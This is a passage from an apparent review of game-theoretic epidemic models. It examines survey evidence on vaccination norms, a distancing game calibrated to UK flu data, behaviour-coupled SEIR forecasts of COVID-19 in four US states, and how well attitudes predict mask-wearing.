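|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, for themselves | 62% | 56% | 72% |
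| Belgium, for a child | 68% | 60% | 76% |
| UK, for themselves | 64% | 62% | 80% |
| UK, for a child | 66% | 64% | 77% |
| France, for themselves | 62% | 59% | 68% |
| France, for a child | 66% | 61% | 70% |

Vaccination coverage in the whole population mattered more than coverage among friends and family, the reverse of the pattern for distancing. People may take high national coverage as a sign that a vaccine is safe and worth having, but see their friends' distancing more as a sign of what those friends expect of them.

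Verelst and colleagues conclude that social norms outweigh free-riding, and that games between rational individuals seem to describe real vaccination decisions poorly. But respondents had to choose one of the vaccines, and free-riding means choosing none. The descriptions also stated separately whether the disease was common or rare. Free-riders benefit from other people's vaccination only because it makes infection rarer, so the coverage figures could not capture most of that motive.

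The motive does appear in the answers about the disease. When the disease was severe, all six groups of respondents wanted the vaccine more if the disease was also common. This added 0.17 to 0.37 units of utility, while a rise in population coverage from 30% to 90% added 0.47 to 0.77 units. Both effects are present and the social one is larger, which supports games that include a norm rather than counting against games in general.

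These estimates also indicate how strong the norm might be. If friends and the general population vaccinate at the same rate, the two coverage effects together correspond to a δ between 0.6 and 1.0 in a logit rule with λ = 1. That is several times the strongest pressure that Oraby and Balogh tried, but at most about half the value of 2 needed for group pressure alone to create two stable outcomes. The comparison assumes that preferences between vaccines carry over to the decision whether to vaccinate at all.

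### A distancing game fitted to influenza data

Even when evidence supports a mechanism, a model containing it may not be able to reproduce an epidemic, and few modellers have checked whether theirs can. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68% fitted their models to data, but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

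*Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve* (Gosak, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) uses influenza data to calibrate a distancing response. In its game, healthy people reduce their contacts because they fear infection, and ill people because they worry about infecting others. Each group has less reason to be careful when the other is careful.

One study compared the game with contacts reported to Flusurvey, a UK web survey, in the 2012 and 2013 flu seasons. When the share of participants with flu-like illness rose by one percentage point, healthy participants had about 0.7 fewer contacts a week and ill ones about 1.1 fewer, from a normal level of 12 to 14. The estimate for ill people was too imprecise to rule out no change. Over the seasons, contacts fell by 30–35% among healthy people and 50–55% among ill ones, without any government restrictions.

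Gosak and colleagues then simulated an epidemic on social networks in which everyone's contacts are multiplied by 3^(−10I), so they fall to a third when 10% of people are infected. This lowered the peak about as much as cutting everyone's contacts by 60–70% or immobilising 40–50% of the population.

The formula comes from the survey, not from solving the game for particular levels of fear and concern. It also applies ill people's response to everyone. Healthy people's contacts would fall to a third only at a prevalence of about 15%, and Gosak and colleagues ran this as a separate case. The survey covered illness rates of roughly 3–8%, so both versions extrapolate beyond its data. The simulations compare hypothetical policies with each other, not forecasts with recorded cases, so they do not measure predictive error.

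The model has no fatigue, memory or social influence, but Gosak and colleagues see a sign of social influence in the data. In the model, healthy people have more contacts when ill people have fewer. In the survey, the two groups' contacts rose and fell together, with one more contact among healthy participants associated with 0.9 more among ill ones. But both groups were reacting to the same flu season, cold weather and school holidays, so their contacts could move together even if each group responded to the other as the model predicts. To test that prediction, the researchers would have to compare weeks with the same level of illness.

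### Forecasting from estimated payoffs

Hong and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, went further and tested forecasts. They combined an SEIR model with imitation dynamics. Compliance x reduces transmission by the factor 1 − x and changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − 20I)(a₀x + b₀(1 − x)) + 20I(a₁x + b₁(1 − x))]

The square bracket is the payoff advantage of complying. The values a₀ and b₀ apply when there is no disease, and a₁ and b₁ when prevalence is 5%. In each pair, a is the advantage when everybody else complies and b the advantage when nobody else does. People prefer to do what others do if a is larger than b, and to free-ride if b is larger.

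This model therefore includes social influence in the copying and potentially in the payoffs. It does not include memory or fatigue, although the paper mentions pandemic fatigue as a reason public health measures became less effective. Hong and colleagues refit the payoffs as more data arrive, so fatigue could appear as a change in the estimated payoffs. A new mask mandate could produce the same change, because the model has no separate term for government rules.

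They tested the model on the first year of COVID-19 in four American states. Since case counts depended on testing, they estimated infections from hospital data, assuming that 7% of infected people went to hospital about nine days later. They fitted the four payoff values to 120 days of data and forecast the next 60 and 90 days. For comparison, they ran the same seasonal SEIR model with no behavioural response. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in infected people per 10,000:

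| State and horizon | With behaviour | Without behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 60 days | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| Texas, 90 days | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona, 60 days | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| Arizona, 90 days | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California, 60 days | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| California, 90 days | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado, 60 days | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Colorado, 90 days | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Including behaviour in the model cut its error by between 31% and 56% in three states. It made little difference in Colorado, where the seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce a second wave. The model underestimated California's winter peak.

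This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, such as Oraby and colleagues' fit to whooping cough data in the UK, but it has a similar weakness because the rival model has no behavioural response. In Texas, Arizona and California, that rival predicted a rapid decline that did not happen. A harder test would use a rival that estimates a changing transmission rate from the same 120 days without assuming any payoffs. Hong and colleagues cite research in which different behavioural models fitted the same COVID-19 data about equally well but implied different epidemic dynamics.

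The forecasts are also more reliable than the estimated payoffs. Hong and colleagues tested their method on artificial epidemics with known payoffs. The method recovered the payoffs closely when infections came in waves. When there was a single peak, it matched the infection curve just as well, but its payoff estimates were far off. In one such case, the errors in the four payoff values added up to 3.6, while the absolute values of the true payoffs added up to only 4.15. A single wave apparently contains too little information to determine the payoffs.

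The estimates for real states are unstable too. With 90 days of data from Texas, a₁ was 1.30 and b₁ was 0.72, so at high prevalence people preferred to do what others did. With 120 days, the values were −0.21 and 1.52, so they preferred to free-ride. The sign of a₁ − b₁ also changed in California and Arizona as more data were added. It seems more likely that hospital data cannot show whether people conform or free-ride than that Texans changed their minds within a month. In Colorado, the estimates always implied free-riding, but they were so large that behaviour there would have to adapt about a hundred times as fast as in the other states.

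### Attitudes as a measure of payoffs

Modellers can also measure payoffs by asking people what they think, for example by using the share of people worried about infection as the perceived risk. *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (Proverbio, Tessarin and Giordano, 2025) examined whether such attitudes track behaviour. It used a survey of Facebook users in nine Italian regions from May 2021 to June 2022, and compared the share of people who usually wore a mask in public with measures of belief and awareness. The belief measures were worry about catching COVID-19 and confidence that masks work. The awareness measures were getting news about the disease from each of seven sources, such as scientists, politicians or friends.

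The links were mostly weak and varied by region. Correlations between awareness and mask-wearing over time ranged from zero to about 0.6, and were generally higher for news from health workers and experts. In Lombardy, worry had a correlation of 0.62 with mask-wearing, so a linear relationship would account for 38% of the variation. According to the paper's abstract, trust explained behaviour poorly, but the analysis left trust out, partly because the data were sparser and partly because it was unclear how to include it.

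Proverbio and colleagues conclude that modellers should use data on behaviour directly where they can, or first check that attitudes and behaviour are proportional in the place they are modelling. Game-theoretic models imply that attitudes and behaviour will not be proportional. Under logit choice with λ = 5, raising the payoff advantage of masks from 0 to 0.2 increases compliance from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 increases compliance only from 95% to 98%. Growing worry would have little visible effect where most people already wear masks, even if everybody acted on it. A weak correlation is therefore a reason not to use worry as a direct substitute for compliance, but it does not show that perceived risk has no influence on people's decisions.

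Mask rules also complicate the comparison. A person who thinks masks are useless may still wear one to avoid a fine, and may stop when the rule ends without changing their mind. A model with payoffs estimated from attitudes would underpredict compliance while the rule was in force, and one with payoffs estimated from behaviour, like that of Hong and colleagues, would overstate fear of infection by including the rule's effect in it. Ye and colleagues' model avoids this in principle by including a separate payoff term for restrictions, but estimating that term requires data on the rules, people's attitudes and their behaviour over the same period.

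Answers also depend on how a questionnaire describes the choice. In an earlier version of the vaccine experiment, run in Flanders, Verelst and colleagues did not say how severe the side effects were, and side effects ranked as the most important feature of a vaccine. In the later version, they specified that severe side effects were highly unlikely and varied only how often mild ones occurred, and side effects ranked near the bottom. A modeller who estimated the perceived risk of a vaccine from the earlier version would predict far more refusal than one who used the later one.
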